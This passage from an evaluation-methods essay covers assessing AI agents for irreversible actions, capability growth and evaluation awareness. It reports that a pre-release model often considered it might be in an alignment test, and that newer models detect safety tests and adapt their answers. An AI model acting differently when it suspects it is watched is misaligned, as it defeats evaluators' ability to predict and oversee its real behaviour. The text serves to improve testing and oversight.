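A judgement based on limited capability needs to be renewed regularly. At the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, task horizons would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

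"Limited capabilities" also covers more than weak one-shot competence. If agents can't do the necessary steps at all, practice and retries won't remove the limit. If they can do each step but not all of them in a row, the replies about rehearsal and reversible steps apply in full. Separate scores for planning and retrying would help assessors tell which of these limits they are relying on.

### Agents that suspect a test

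A test can predict behaviour in real use only if the agent behaves similarly in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

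An agent that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, and the 96% comes from alignment tests, so the share may be lower in tests of ordinary work. But the problem is especially awkward for tests of irreversible actions, because nothing in a test is truly irreversible. An agent that suspects it is being tested may take more care than usual because someone is watching, or less because no real records are at stake, so the evaluator can't assume the error goes in a particular direction.

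Comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion would help, but it could require many runs. If only 4% of runs show no signs of suspicion, it takes about 7,500 runs to collect 299 of them. Some agents in those 299 runs may also have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Realistic data and tool responses should make suspicion less common, because inconsistencies can reveal that a run is a test.

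Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by collecting first attempts from real work. The agent does the job as usual, but the software holds every irreversible action until a person has checked it. The evaluator records whether the action was right as first proposed. A wrong action does no harm as long as the reviewer catches it. An agent that knows about the review may rely on it, so the reviewer shouldn't give it feedback before it commits to the action. A contractor that moves databases for many clients would need 62 reviewed deletions in a row without a correction to support the 95.2% threshold, and 299 to support 99%.
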